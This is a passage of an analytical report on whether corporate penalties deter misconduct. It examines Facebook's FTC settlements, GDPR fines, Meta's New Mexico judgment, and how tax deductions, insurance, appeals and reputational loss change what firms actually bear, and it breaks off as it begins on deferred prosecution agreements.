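The mortgage settlements don't show whether fines deter banks, because the crisis had already wrecked the market for such securities and few banks could have repeated the offence. Currency trading carried on as before, so the conduct of Barclays and UBS after 2012 is better evidence, and it suggests that fines failed to deter them. The Wells Fargo case suggests that penalties can change a large bank's conduct, but mainly because of the cap on its growth. In early 2018, after $185 million in penalties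 and a year and a half of public outrage, the Federal Reserve still found the bank's controls inadequate. The bank met the regulator's conditions only after the Federal Reserve capped its growth until it did so.

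## Facebook's FTC orders and the GDPR fines

The Federal Reserve could forbid Wells Fargo to grow because it supervises banks directly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against most other companies, has much weaker powers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of customers' privacy. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled its first FTC privacy case in 2011, but paid $5 billion when it settled the second in 2019.

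### Why the FTC needs an earlier order

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include a company breaking its own privacy promises. But Congress attached no fine to that general ban. The FTC first has to obtain an order against the company, usually a consent order. If the company breaches it, the Justice Department can ask a court for a civil penalty. In 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation, according to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019). Congress did attach penalties to some narrower rules, such as those on telemarketing and children's data.

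This resembles the escalating fines that work on polluting factories, except that the first violation carries no fine. A company that has never been under an order can break its promises for years, settle, and usually keep the profit. The FTC used to ask courts to make companies give up such profits, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section of the FTC Act the agency had relied on did not allow this.

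### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in several ways. It had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It had also promised that outside apps would see only the data they needed, when they could see nearly all of a user's personal data. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to stop misrepresenting how it protected personal information and to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and pay an outside firm to assess it every two years.

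Facebook still let apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. A personality quiz gathered data this way on as many as 87 million people, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), and the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the data to profile American voters. Facebook knew about the misuse in December 2015, but the public learned of it only when a whistleblower came forward in 2018, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*.

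The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018 and found that the quiz was part of a wider pattern. Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would stop giving apps access to friends' data, but it let existing developers continue for at least another year and some favoured ones until 2018. According to internal documents, Facebook let apps keep collecting excessive data if their advertising spending was above a threshold, and cut off access for those below it. PwC was assessing Facebook's privacy programme throughout this period, but these outside checks, part of the 2012 order, did not stop the violations.

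The spending threshold is better evidence of a financial motive than the Ford memo is, because it shows that Facebook weighed its own privacy rules against advertising revenue. But nothing Chopra cites shows managers estimating how much the FTC might fine the company.

### How large was $5 billion?

The three commissioners who approved the settlement noted that the penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. But the violations lasted for several years, and the penalty was only 3% of Facebook's total revenue from 2012 to 2018, which was about $167 billion.

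MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked in July 2019. As in the bank cases, the rise is weak evidence that the fine was too small, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. It is better evidence that investors did not expect the settlement's other terms to restrict Facebook's advertising business, since that expectation would probably have lowered the share price.

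### The dispute over Facebook's gain

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) defended the penalty, noting that it was more than 20 times the largest fine under Europe's data-protection law at the time. As a share of profit, it was almost double the most that any court had awarded in an FTC case.

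Chopra objected that none of this measured what Facebook had earned by breaking the order. When Google breached an FTC order, the FTC estimated that it had gained at most $4 million, and in 2012 obtained a penalty of $22.5 million, more than five times as much. At the same ratio, $5 billion would be enough only if Facebook had gained less than $900 million, or about 0.5% of its revenue from 2012 to 2018. Even if the penalty only had to match the gain, and nearly all the extra revenue was profit, $5 billion would be enough only if the violations had added less than 3% to revenue over that period.

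Chopra thought that the true gain was probably well above $5 billion. Surveys suggested that as many as 75% of users were interested in tighter privacy settings. He argued that if they had known how to opt out of sharing, Facebook would have been less attractive to the app developers it was courting. The argument is reasonable, but he had no figure for the gain either. Facebook's revenue grew elevenfold in those years, and it might have grown almost as fast if its privacy settings had not misled users.

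Simons and his colleagues could have asked for an estimate of Facebook's gain before they settled. Even a rough one would have shown whether the $5 billion penalty was plausibly more than that gain or only a fraction of it.

### Would a court have ordered more?

Simons and colleagues argued that Facebook's $5 billion penalty should be compared with what the FTC could have won at trial. The largest civil penalty any court had awarded in an FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network. That was about 0.02% of the theoretical maximum in the case, which was more than $727 billion. They concluded that a judge was highly unlikely to impose anything close to $5 billion on Facebook, and that a trial would take years.

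The second dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, preferred to take that risk and wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in open court, according to *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019), published by the conservative website NewsBusters. Chopra thought Facebook had more to fear from a trial than the majority believed. Besides the company's gain, judges consider the harm to the public, the company's ability to pay, its good or bad faith and the need to uphold the FTC's authority, and he believed all four pointed to a larger penalty.

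Later events support each side in part. Chopra had counted on the FTC's power to make Facebook give up its gains, and a lawsuit filed in 2019 could easily still have been in court when the Supreme Court took that power away. But a judge has since ordered Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, to pay five times the FTC's penalty in a case that grew out of the same scandal.

New Mexico sued in 2021 over Facebook's public statements about privacy and content moderation. In September 2026 a jury found nearly 43.9 million violations of the state's consumer protection law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219.5 billion. Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'* reports that the judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October, or 11% of the maximum. Meta has said it will appeal.

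The New Mexico case is an imperfect guide to what a federal judge would have done in 2019, because the state has only about two million people and its judge applied state law after a full trial. The outcome also surprised experts. Six other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August 2026 for a total of about $459 million, which is closer to what Simons and colleagues would have predicted. Still, Meta's own lawyers told the New Mexico judge that the penalty should be no more than about $3.4 billion, which is more than two thirds of what the FTC had collected for the whole country.

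The state's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion because they thought Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares were up 2% just after the announcement, according to Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026), although Meta was due to report its quarterly earnings the same day. The penalty is a little over 1% of Meta's market value of nearly $2 trillion, and investors may also expect the appeal to reduce it. If Meta loses the appeal, it will also owe interest at 15% a year, according to Engadget's *Meta ordered to cough up $25 billion in New Mexico privacy case*, or $3.75 billion for each year it has not paid.

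### The release from other claims

In return for the $5 billion and Facebook's new duties, the FTC released the company from all claims that it had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including claims the FTC did not know about. The FTC also gave up the general consumer protection claims that it knew about by that date. Chopra could not find another FTC order with a release this broad. He argued that it rewarded Facebook for not disclosing its violations, and that the public could not tell what the FTC had forgiven. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) objected that the release would stop the FTC from acting on other problems it already knew about.

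Simons and colleagues replied that releases are a normal part of settlement negotiations, and that the staff had reviewed millions of pages in an investigation lasting more than a year. They added that the FTC could still act on general consumer protection violations it had not known about.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the FTC can usually seek penalties only for breaches of an order, and it gave up its claims for unknown breaches of the 2012 order. For other unknown violations, it kept little more than the power to obtain another order. The expected penalty for anything Facebook had concealed therefore fell almost to zero on the day of the settlement, unless a court later set the release aside. The release did not bind the states, so New Mexico could sue.

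It also protected Facebook's officers and directors, including Zuckerberg. Shareholders later challenged that protection in court. Chopra pointed out that the majority cited no sworn testimony from any of the officers or directors.

### The business model

Facebook earns its money by using personal data to target advertising, and the dissenters thought the violations followed from this. A company that profits from every extra piece of data has a reason to mislead people about how much it collects. Chopra complained that the settlement put no real limit on what Facebook could collect. Facebook had to document the privacy risks of a new product and the safeguards it had rejected, but it could still launch the product. He compared this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them.

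Simons and colleagues answered that the FTC enforces a general law and cannot write rules for an industry through one settlement, and that Congress should decide how much data companies may collect. They were probably right about the limits of the FTC's power in court, since a judge would have restricted only conduct related to the violations the FTC had proved. But this also means that if Facebook's incentive to collect data stayed the same, deterrence would depend almost entirely on the threat of another large penalty.

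### The new duties, and the attempt to tighten them

The 2019 settlement took effect in April 2020 as a new order, which imposed these main duties:

- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg can't remove its members for doing their job in good faith.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers each certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's terms, and face personal penalties for a false certificate.
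- An outside assessor, whom the FTC can dismiss, reviews the programme every two years and meets the committee every quarter.
- Facebook reports to the FTC within 30 days when someone compromises the data of 500 or more users.
- App developers lose access if they do not justify the data they collect, however much revenue they bring in.
- Facebook obtains consent before using facial recognition in ways that go beyond what it has told users.

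Some of these duties directly address the 2012 order's failures. For example, the rule on developers prohibits the advertising threshold. However, Chopra noted that the privacy committee could not veto any management decision. The duties make violations easier to detect, which should raise the expected penalty, but only if the FTC acts on what it learns.

Simons and colleagues had warned that the FTC could argue for a penalty greater than $5 billion after another violation. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to comply fully with the order, citing gaps the assessor had found in its privacy programme. It also accused the company of misleading parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app, and of misrepresenting the access it gave some developers. Some of the alleged conduct predated the 2019 settlement, and Meta disputed the allegations.

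The FTC proposed to rewrite the order rather than ask for a larger penalty. Its *Order to Show Cause* cites changed facts and the public interest, two grounds on which the FTC Act lets the commission modify an order. The changes would ban Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or improve its algorithms, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no serious gaps. *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) adds that Meta could lose the right to train AI on minors' data.

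The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* called the proposal extraordinary. Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted for it, doubted that the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations. Companies would have less reason to settle if the FTC could add any restriction it liked to an old order, but if it could add none, an order could not keep up with a company that changes its products every year.

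Meta sued to stop the FTC's proceeding. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, refused to halt it while Meta appealed, and in January 2025 the FTC rejected Meta's objections to its authority. But in May 2025 the appeals court revived a separate Meta challenge, which a lower-court judge had dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. The government was still defending the FTC's power in April 2026, after a change of president. On 12 November, three and a half years after the FTC proposed the new restrictions, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only his court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

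The FTC can also agree to drop an order, which deters a company from repeating a violation only while it remains in force. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

### How European regulators set a fine

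The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, avoids the FTC's first-violation problem. A national regulator can fine a company for a first violation and order it to stop using the data. The maximum fine is the higher of €10 million and 2% of worldwide annual turnover for violations such as poor record-keeping or security. For more serious violations, such as using data without a legal basis or sending it abroad unlawfully, it is the higher of €20 million and 4%. Turnover means the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by running the activity through a small subsidiary.

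The European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit together, has published guidelines for calculating fines. The regulator first judges how serious the violation is, which determines a starting amount:

| Seriousness | Starting amount, as a share of the legal maximum | For a company with €100 billion turnover and a 4% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% to 10% | Up to €400 million |
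| Medium | 10% to 20% | €400 million to €800 million |
| High | 20% to 100% | €800 million to €4 billion |

The regulator then raises or lowers the amount for circumstances such as earlier violations, cooperation and intent, and finally checks that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The law lists the company's financial gain among these circumstances, but the regulator does not have to estimate it.

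Fines rarely come near the cap. For a violation of medium seriousness, the starting amount is at most a fifth of the cap, and a regulator that goes much higher has to persuade a court that the fine is proportionate. The cap depends on worldwide revenue, but the violation may concern one product in Europe. One country's regulator leads each case. Ireland oversees most of the large American technology companies because their European head offices are there, and other regulators have often thought its fines too low. Ireland first proposed to fine the messaging service WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €30 million to €50 million, according to UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines*. The other regulators made it raise the fine to €225 million.

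### The largest fines and where they stand

The largest fine below is the €1.2 billion Meta received in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Each percentage is the fine as a share of the group's revenue in the year before the decision. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is private, so its revenue figure comes from press estimates.

| Company and year of fine | Amount | Share of group revenue | Share of the 4% cap | Status in late 2026 |
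|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% | Under challenge when last reported, in February |
| Amazon, 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% | Annulled in March; new decision in preparation |
| TikTok, 2025 | €530 million | about 0.4% | about 9% | Upheld by Ireland's High Court in June |
| WhatsApp (Meta), 2021 | €225 million | 0.3% | 7% | Back before a lower EU court |

The FTC's $5 billion penalty was a larger share of revenue than any of these GDPR fines, and more than twice the 4% maximum. Chopra argued that the comparison was unfair to the GDPR, because Facebook's many violations over several years could have brought several fines. His argument holds only if the violations were separate, since the GDPR caps the total fine for linked uses of data at the maximum for the most serious violation.

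Luxembourg's regulator lost the Amazon case because it had not shown that Amazon broke the law intentionally or negligently, and had not properly considered other sanctions, according to HWSW's *Megúszta az Amazon a gigászi GDPR bírságot*. In August 2026 the regulator was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026).

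In February 2026 the EU's top court ruled in the WhatsApp case that companies can challenge the Board's decisions directly. The ruling could affect many more fines, since at least ten similar appeals were pending, nearly all of them Meta's. Foo and Halpin (2026), in *EU top court backs WhatsApp challenge to increased €225m privacy fine*, report that Ireland had by then collected only €17.5 million of more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies. Meta therefore cannot have paid the €1.2 billion fine.

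Even the maximum fine can be too small to deter a company. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its worldwide revenue in the EU, and a sixth of that EU revenue comes from unlawful ad targeting. If nearly all of the extra revenue is profit, the company gains about 4% of its worldwide revenue each year. The maximum fine would cancel one year of that gain, but cases often take several years to decide.

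### Share prices and data practices

Adrian Ford and colleagues studied how the share prices of listed companies, mostly European, moved after GDPR fines. On average the companies lost about 1% of their market value within three days, which was usually far more than the fine. Investors may have expected lost customers or further penalties. The sample was small and most of the fines were modest, so the result is weak evidence about a company like Meta, which faces new privacy cases almost every year.

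Research on data practices has mostly examined the law and its enforcement rather than individual fines, whose effects are hard to isolate. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of outside technology companies, many of which collect visitors' data, by 15%. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, but the sites were still using fewer advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. Regulators had issued hardly any large fines by then, so the websites were presumably responding to the risk of enforcement.

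Bernhard Ganglmair, Julia Krämer and Jacopo Gambato found a similar pattern in the privacy policies of German companies. The policies disclosed more after 2018 but did not become easier to read, although the GDPR requires both. Policies were easier to read where regulators had larger budgets, though companies in those states may already have been more careful. Still, both studies fit the evidence from paper mills that firms respond to the chance that a regulator will act.

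### Did money or orders change Meta?

Meta says it has spent billions of dollars on its privacy programme since 2019. That may be more than it paid the FTC, but the spending does not show that Meta stopped misleading users. In 2021 it shut down Facebook's facial recognition system, a year and a half after the FTC's new order restricted its use. Meta had also just agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over facial recognition, so the order may not have been the main reason.

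The effect of orders is easier to see in Europe. Meta used to cite its contract with users as the legal basis for targeting advertising at them. In January 2023 Ireland fined it €390 million, about 0.4% of its revenue, and gave it three months to comply. Meta switched its legal basis to "legitimate interests" and continued targeting. That summer the EU's top court ruled against its reasoning, and Norway's regulator banned the practice there, enforcing the ban with daily penalties. In August Meta said it would ask for consent, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. From November, European users had to choose between accepting targeted advertising and paying for a version without it.

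The fine alone led Meta to change its legal argument, but Meta changed what users saw only after a court rejected that argument and a regulator ordered it to stop. That change was limited, and in 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, because the Commission did not consider "pay or consent" a real choice.

Amazon's case is harder to interpret because the regulator both fined it €746 million and ordered it to end the violation. HWSW reports that the regulator acknowledged that Amazon had brought its advertising system into line with the law as a result of the case. Amazon did this while still contesting the fine, and either the fine or the order could have been the cause.

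Orders to stop a practice can also fail. Along with its €1.2 billion fine, Meta received an order to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The European Commission approved a new legal arrangement for such transfers before the deadline, so Meta never had to stop. The Irish High Court upheld TikTok's fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order to stop sending data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The order probably threatens TikTok more than the fine, which is a single payment worth about a day and a half of ByteDance's revenue. Cutting off access from China would force the company to reorganise how its engineers there work on the app.

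## From the announced penalty to what the firm bears

Bank of America's $16.65 billion and Meta's €1.2 billion were headline penalties, the totals that the authorities announced. Deterrence depends on the effective cost, which is what a firm and its owners bear after discounts, tax deductions, insurance, appeals and delay. The effective cost is often well below the headline penalty, though a firm can lose far more than that penalty if its customers or investors stop trusting it.

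### Discounts before the announcement

Prosecutors make some reductions before they announce a penalty, so the announced figure already includes them. In US federal criminal cases, sentencing guidelines produce a range for the fine. Under the policy that the Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted in 2023, a company that reported its own crime could get up to 75% off the bottom of that range, and one that only cooperated with the investigation could get up to 50%. In return, the authorities learn of violations and culprits they might have missed.

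Authorities gain much less when they reduce a fine because the firm says it can't pay, or because they fear the fine would hurt its employees and customers. In *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, Atkinson (2023) found that at least 96% of US federal penalties by value come from agencies whose rules provide for such reductions. He also examined the records of 1,911 firms that federal courts sentenced between 2002 and 2020. Concerns about ability to pay led to a lower fine for 20.5% of the solvent firms and 54.2% of those in financial distress.

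Most of these firms were probably small. Where the records gave the number of employees, the average was 206. Among listed companies, reductions were rarer but much larger. Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen collected 486 criminal settlements with listed companies from 1997 to 2011 and found 20 in which inability to pay had lowered the fine. In the 13 cases where they could work out the guideline range, the companies paid $1.08 billion in total, against a combined range of $9.2 billion to $10.8 billion. Some of that gap may reflect credit for cooperation.

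The memory-chip maker Hynix pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2005. Its guideline fine range was $268 million to $537 million, but prosecutors accepted $185 million over five years without interest, partly to avoid endangering the company. If Hynix paid in equal instalments at the end of each year, the fine was worth about $140 million at a 10% discount rate, roughly half the bottom of the range. Although Hynix owed more within the next year than it held in cash, its shares were worth $2.16 billion and it made an operating profit of $310 million in the first quarter of 2005.

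Atkinson concludes that officials often mistake a shortage of cash for an inability to pay, although a firm with valuable assets can usually borrow or issue new shares. Ten of the 13 listed companies had a market value above the top of their guideline range. This is a lenient test of ability to pay, because a fine close to a firm's whole market value would deter lenders. The homebuilder Beazer, for example, was worth only 40% more than its fine. The aluminium producer Alcoa could much more clearly have paid a larger penalty. Its market value was 21 times its 2014 penalty for bribery, yet prosecutors accepted less than it had earned from the bribes, partly to protect its ability to compete. With a penalty that small, the bribery would have been profitable even if Alcoa had been certain of being caught.

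The largest firms can rarely claim that a fine would bankrupt them, but their lawyers can argue that a prosecution would hurt employees or whole markets. Lanny Breuer, who then ran the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in 2012 that he had often heard such predictions from companies and sometimes found them compelling.

### What the headline total counts

An announced total can include money that the firm will pay only if it misbehaves again. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion for breaking US export controls, but the authorities suspended $300 million of it for a seven-year probation period. A suspended sum serves as a threat against further violations and does not add to the original punishment. ZTE broke the terms within about a year, and a new settlement cost it a further $1 billion.

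In Bank of America's 2014 settlement, the $7 billion of relief for homeowners and communities is the hardest part to value. The bank put its cash payments at $9.65 billion, according to PBS (2014), made up of the $5 billion civil penalty and $4.65 billion that mostly settled claims by federal agencies and states. The Justice Department said the relief included reducing the debts of people who owed more than their homes were worth, making new loans, financing affordable rental housing and donating to communities. An independent monitor would check the bank's progress, and the bank would have to pay any shortfall in cash after August 2018.

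These forms of relief cost the bank different amounts. A donation costs its full value, while a new loan to a reliable borrower may earn a profit. The cost of reducing a mortgage depends on what the borrower would otherwise have done. Suppose a homeowner owes $200,000 on a house worth $140,000, and the bank would recover $110,000 by repossessing and selling it. If the bank cuts the debt to $140,000, the relief is $60,000. A borrower who was about to default may now repay in full, which leaves the bank up to $30,000 better off than if it had repossessed the house. But if the borrower would have gone on paying the original debt, the bank loses the whole $60,000. The bank therefore has a reason to offer relief to the borrowers most likely to default. These borrowers may also need it most, so relief that costs the bank little can still be worth a great deal to homeowners.

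The mix of payments can matter more than the total. JPMorgan settled for $13 billion and Citigroup for $7 billion, both over mortgage securities. But Citigroup's civil penalty was $4 billion, twice JPMorgan's, as BuzzFeed News noted.

### What the firm can deduct from its taxes

A company normally pays tax on its profit after subtracting business expenses, so a $100 million expense costs it only $79 million at the current US corporate tax rate of 21%. Section 162(f) of the US tax code has long prevented companies from deducting fines. Before December 2017 it covered only fines and "similar" penalties, and companies could usually deduct compensation, even when they paid it to the government. Many settlements did not specify which payments were penalties and which were compensation. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a deduction of about $95 million for the dialysis company Fresenius, whose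 fraud settlement had no terms on tax.

Since the change, a company can't deduct anything it pays to a government, or at a government's direction, over a violation or possible violation of the law. The main exception is for money that compensates victims, repairs damage or brings the company into compliance. The settlement or court order must identify the payment as such, and the company must be able to prove that it served that purpose. Damages in a purely private lawsuit remain deductible, usually including punitive damages.

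BP's settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how much a company could deduct under the old rule. In 2015 BP agreed to pay up to $20.8 billion, of which only $5.5 billion was a civil penalty under the Clean Water Act. The consumer group U.S. PIRG estimated that BP could deduct the other $15.3 billion, which would save it about $5.35 billion at the 35% tax rate of the time. The new rule might not have reduced this deduction much, because most of the money was for restoring the coast and compensating states, and such payments can still be deducted if the agreement has the right wording. Companies can now bargain for that wording, and an agency that wants to announce a large total can concede it at no cost to its own budget, because the Treasury bears the loss.

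The firm will normally have paid tax on its gain, so these deductions are less of a loophole than critics often suggest. If it earns $100 million from a violation and pays 21% tax, it keeps $79 million. Paying $100 million in deductible compensation also costs it $79 million after tax, which leaves it where it started. A $100 million fine that it can't deduct would leave it $21 million worse off than before the violation. Deductible compensation equal to the taxed gain therefore cancels that gain but doesn't punish the firm further.

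The following invented example shows how far these adjustments can reduce a $1,000 million settlement.

| Part of the settlement | Announced | Cost to the firm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for customers | $400 million | $120 million | Each dollar of relief costs 30 cents |
| Compensation | $300 million | $237 million | Deductible at 21% |
| Penalty | $300 million | $300 million | Not deductible |
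| Total | $1,000 million | $657 million | |

The firm bears about two thirds of the headline penalty, or $657 million, before any allowance for delay. Since this is an after-tax cost, it should be compared with the after-tax gain from the violation. It would offset the gain from a violation that earned up to about $832 million before tax if punishment were certain, or about $208 million if the chance of punishment were 25%.

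By the same method, Bank of America bore roughly $10.1 billion of the $16.65 billion, assuming the 2014 tax rate of 35% and that the bank could deduct all of the $4.65 billion. The main uncertainty is how much the relief cost the bank. At 10 cents per dollar of relief, the total would be $8.7 billion, and at full value it would be $15 billion.

### Which penalties insurers will pay

Courts and legislatures often bar companies from insuring against fines, because a company whose insurer pays has little reason to obey the law. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids the firms it regulates to insure against its fines. California's insurance code bars cover for fines in criminal cases and for penalties that public prosecutors win under the state's false-advertising and unfair-competition laws. In 2018 the law firm DLA Piper and the insurance broker Aon reviewed 30 European countries and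 judged that a company could insure a GDPR fine in only two of them, Finland and Norway, and that the law was unclear in eight others.

Compensation and legal costs are easier to insure than penalties, so how a payment is classified also affects how much of it the firm bears. In 2006 the securities firm Bear Stearns agreed to pay $160 million in disgorgement and a $90 million penalty for helping customers trade improperly in mutual funds. It then claimed $140 million of the disgorgement from its insurers, arguing that this part represented its customers' profits, not its own. In 2021, 13 years after JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns, New York's highest court agreed that the $140 million was not a penalty under the policy.

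Companies usually buy separate insurance for their directors and senior managers. It pays their legal costs and many settlements, and it reimburses the company when the company pays on their behalf. The policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but only once a court has made a final finding of it, so managers who settle first generally stay covered. In 2019 insurers agreed to pay the whole $240 million settlement of shareholders' claims against Wells Fargo's directors and managers over the fake accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission tries to prevent insurance from covering its own penalties by making people who settle promise not to claim them from an insurer.

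Insurance probably reduces the effective cost of a penalty less for a very large firm than for a small one. Policies have limits, often a few hundred million dollars for directors' cover, and a multibillion-dollar settlement exceeds them. Insurance may matter most to the managers, who might otherwise have to contribute to a settlement from their own savings.

### Appeals, delay and fines that nobody has collected

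In Ireland, a fine from the Data Protection Commission becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the commission can't collect it during an appeal. Companies have 28 days to appeal, and they challenged 13 of 15 decisions examined in The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in GDPR fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

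The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, last updated in April 2026, lists 21 fines that the regulator had collected. The largest was €17 million, from Meta, and none of the others was above €750,000. More than half came from public bodies, such as councils, universities and the Department of Health, and the smallest, €1,500, came from a charity. Companies were appealing against every fine above €17 million. In November, Google also appealed against a €403 million fine for its use of location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

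A company that owes no interest on a fine gains by delaying payment. If Meta pays its 2023 fine of €1.2 billion in 2029 without interest, a discount rate of 10% reduces the cost to about €677 million in 2023 money. Each year of delay is initially worth roughly €120 million, probably far more than the lawyers charge. An appeal can therefore be profitable even if the company expects to lose. New Mexico's 15% interest on its $25 billion judgment removes most of that incentive. In the invented settlement above, a five-year delay at the same 10% discount rate would reduce the firm's cost from $657 million to $408 million.

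Even so, Meta has already accounted for uncollected fines. By the end of 2025 its main Irish company had set aside almost €4 billion for possible regulatory fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). That is more than the €2.8 billion of Irish data-protection fines it was appealing. Companies generally record such a provision when they think they will probably have to pay. Meta's Irish company added €922 million in 2025, which reduced its pre-tax profit by more than a fifth, to €3.32 billion. Shareholders can therefore already see much of the cost, but Meta can use the money until the appeals end.

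EU competition fines work differently. A company that appeals must either pay the European Commission provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains much less from delay. It can still get most of the money back. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for trying to shut out its rival AMD. The later history, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) recounts it, took 16 years:

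- In 2014 the EU's General Court rejected Intel's appeal.
- In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, set that judgment aside and sent the case back.
- In 2022 the General Court annulled a large part of the decision, because the Commission had not adequately proved some of the conduct.
- In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the conduct that remained, which was restricting how three computer makers used AMD's processors.
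- In December 2025 the General Court reduced the fine to €237 million, partly because those restrictions affected relatively few computers.

The remaining fine is 22% of the original. Intel had demanded €593 million in interest on the money it got back. The Commission paid €515.5 million in November 2024, according to PYMNTS, and Intel dropped two lawsuits after the settlement, MLex reported. Intel has received about €278 million more in interest than it now owes in fines. The interest compensates Intel for being without €1.06 billion for over a decade, at a little over 3% a year, and is not a reward for breaking the law.

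The courts cut Intel's fine because the Commission had not proved everything it claimed, and correcting that is the purpose of an appeal. But a company that plans a violation will also allow for a possible reduction. If it expects half of a fine to survive on appeal, its expected penalty is half the announced amount.

### When lost reputation costs more than the fine

All of these adjustments except interest reduce the cost, but damage to a firm's reputation can raise it. An earlier paper by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), examined 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. The legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies' market value fell by far more when the misconduct came to light.

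Part of such a fall corrects a share price that false accounts had inflated, and another part reflects the fines and lawsuits that investors expect. Karpoff and his co-authors subtracted both and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning lower sales and higher costs of borrowing and doing business. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. Because it is a remainder, it may include the effect of other bad news, such as signs that the business was weaker than investors had thought. Even if half of it had nothing to do with reputation, the rest would be nearly four times the legal penalties.

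In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found a similar pattern in penalties that UK financial regulators had imposed since 2001. The regulators usually announced a case only once they had set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day, which makes the effect on the share price easier to measure. On average, the reputational loss was almost nine times the fine, but it occurred only when the misconduct had harmed the firm's customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, the share price didn't fall and may even have risen slightly.

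Customers and investors who feel cheated can take their money elsewhere or demand better terms, but strangers harmed by a company have no business with it to withdraw. Research on American companies fits this explanation. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damage to their reputations. In the bribery cases, the companies that lost most had also deceived their investors.

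Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, a loss many times larger than the later $5 billion penalty. The shares had recovered by mid-May, perhaps because the company's revenue comes from advertisers, who kept buying ads even though users had reason to feel deceived.

Reputation is therefore least likely to deter a firm when its victims do not do business with it. The people who drank polluted water near DuPont's plant did not buy its chemicals, so they could not punish the company by buying elsewhere, and nearly all of the deterrence had to come from the law.

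## Settlements without conviction and repeat offending, with the case of Boeing

When a firm's victims do not do business with it, a criminal conviction may be the most serious legal threat it faces. A convicted company can lose licences and government contracts, which may cost it far more than the fine. But in many of the largest US cases, prosecutors agree not to seek a conviction if the company admits the crime, pays a penalty and promises to reform. Such an agreement deters further violations only if the company expects prosecutors to act when it breaks its promises.

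### How the agreements work

A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) usually goes through these steps:

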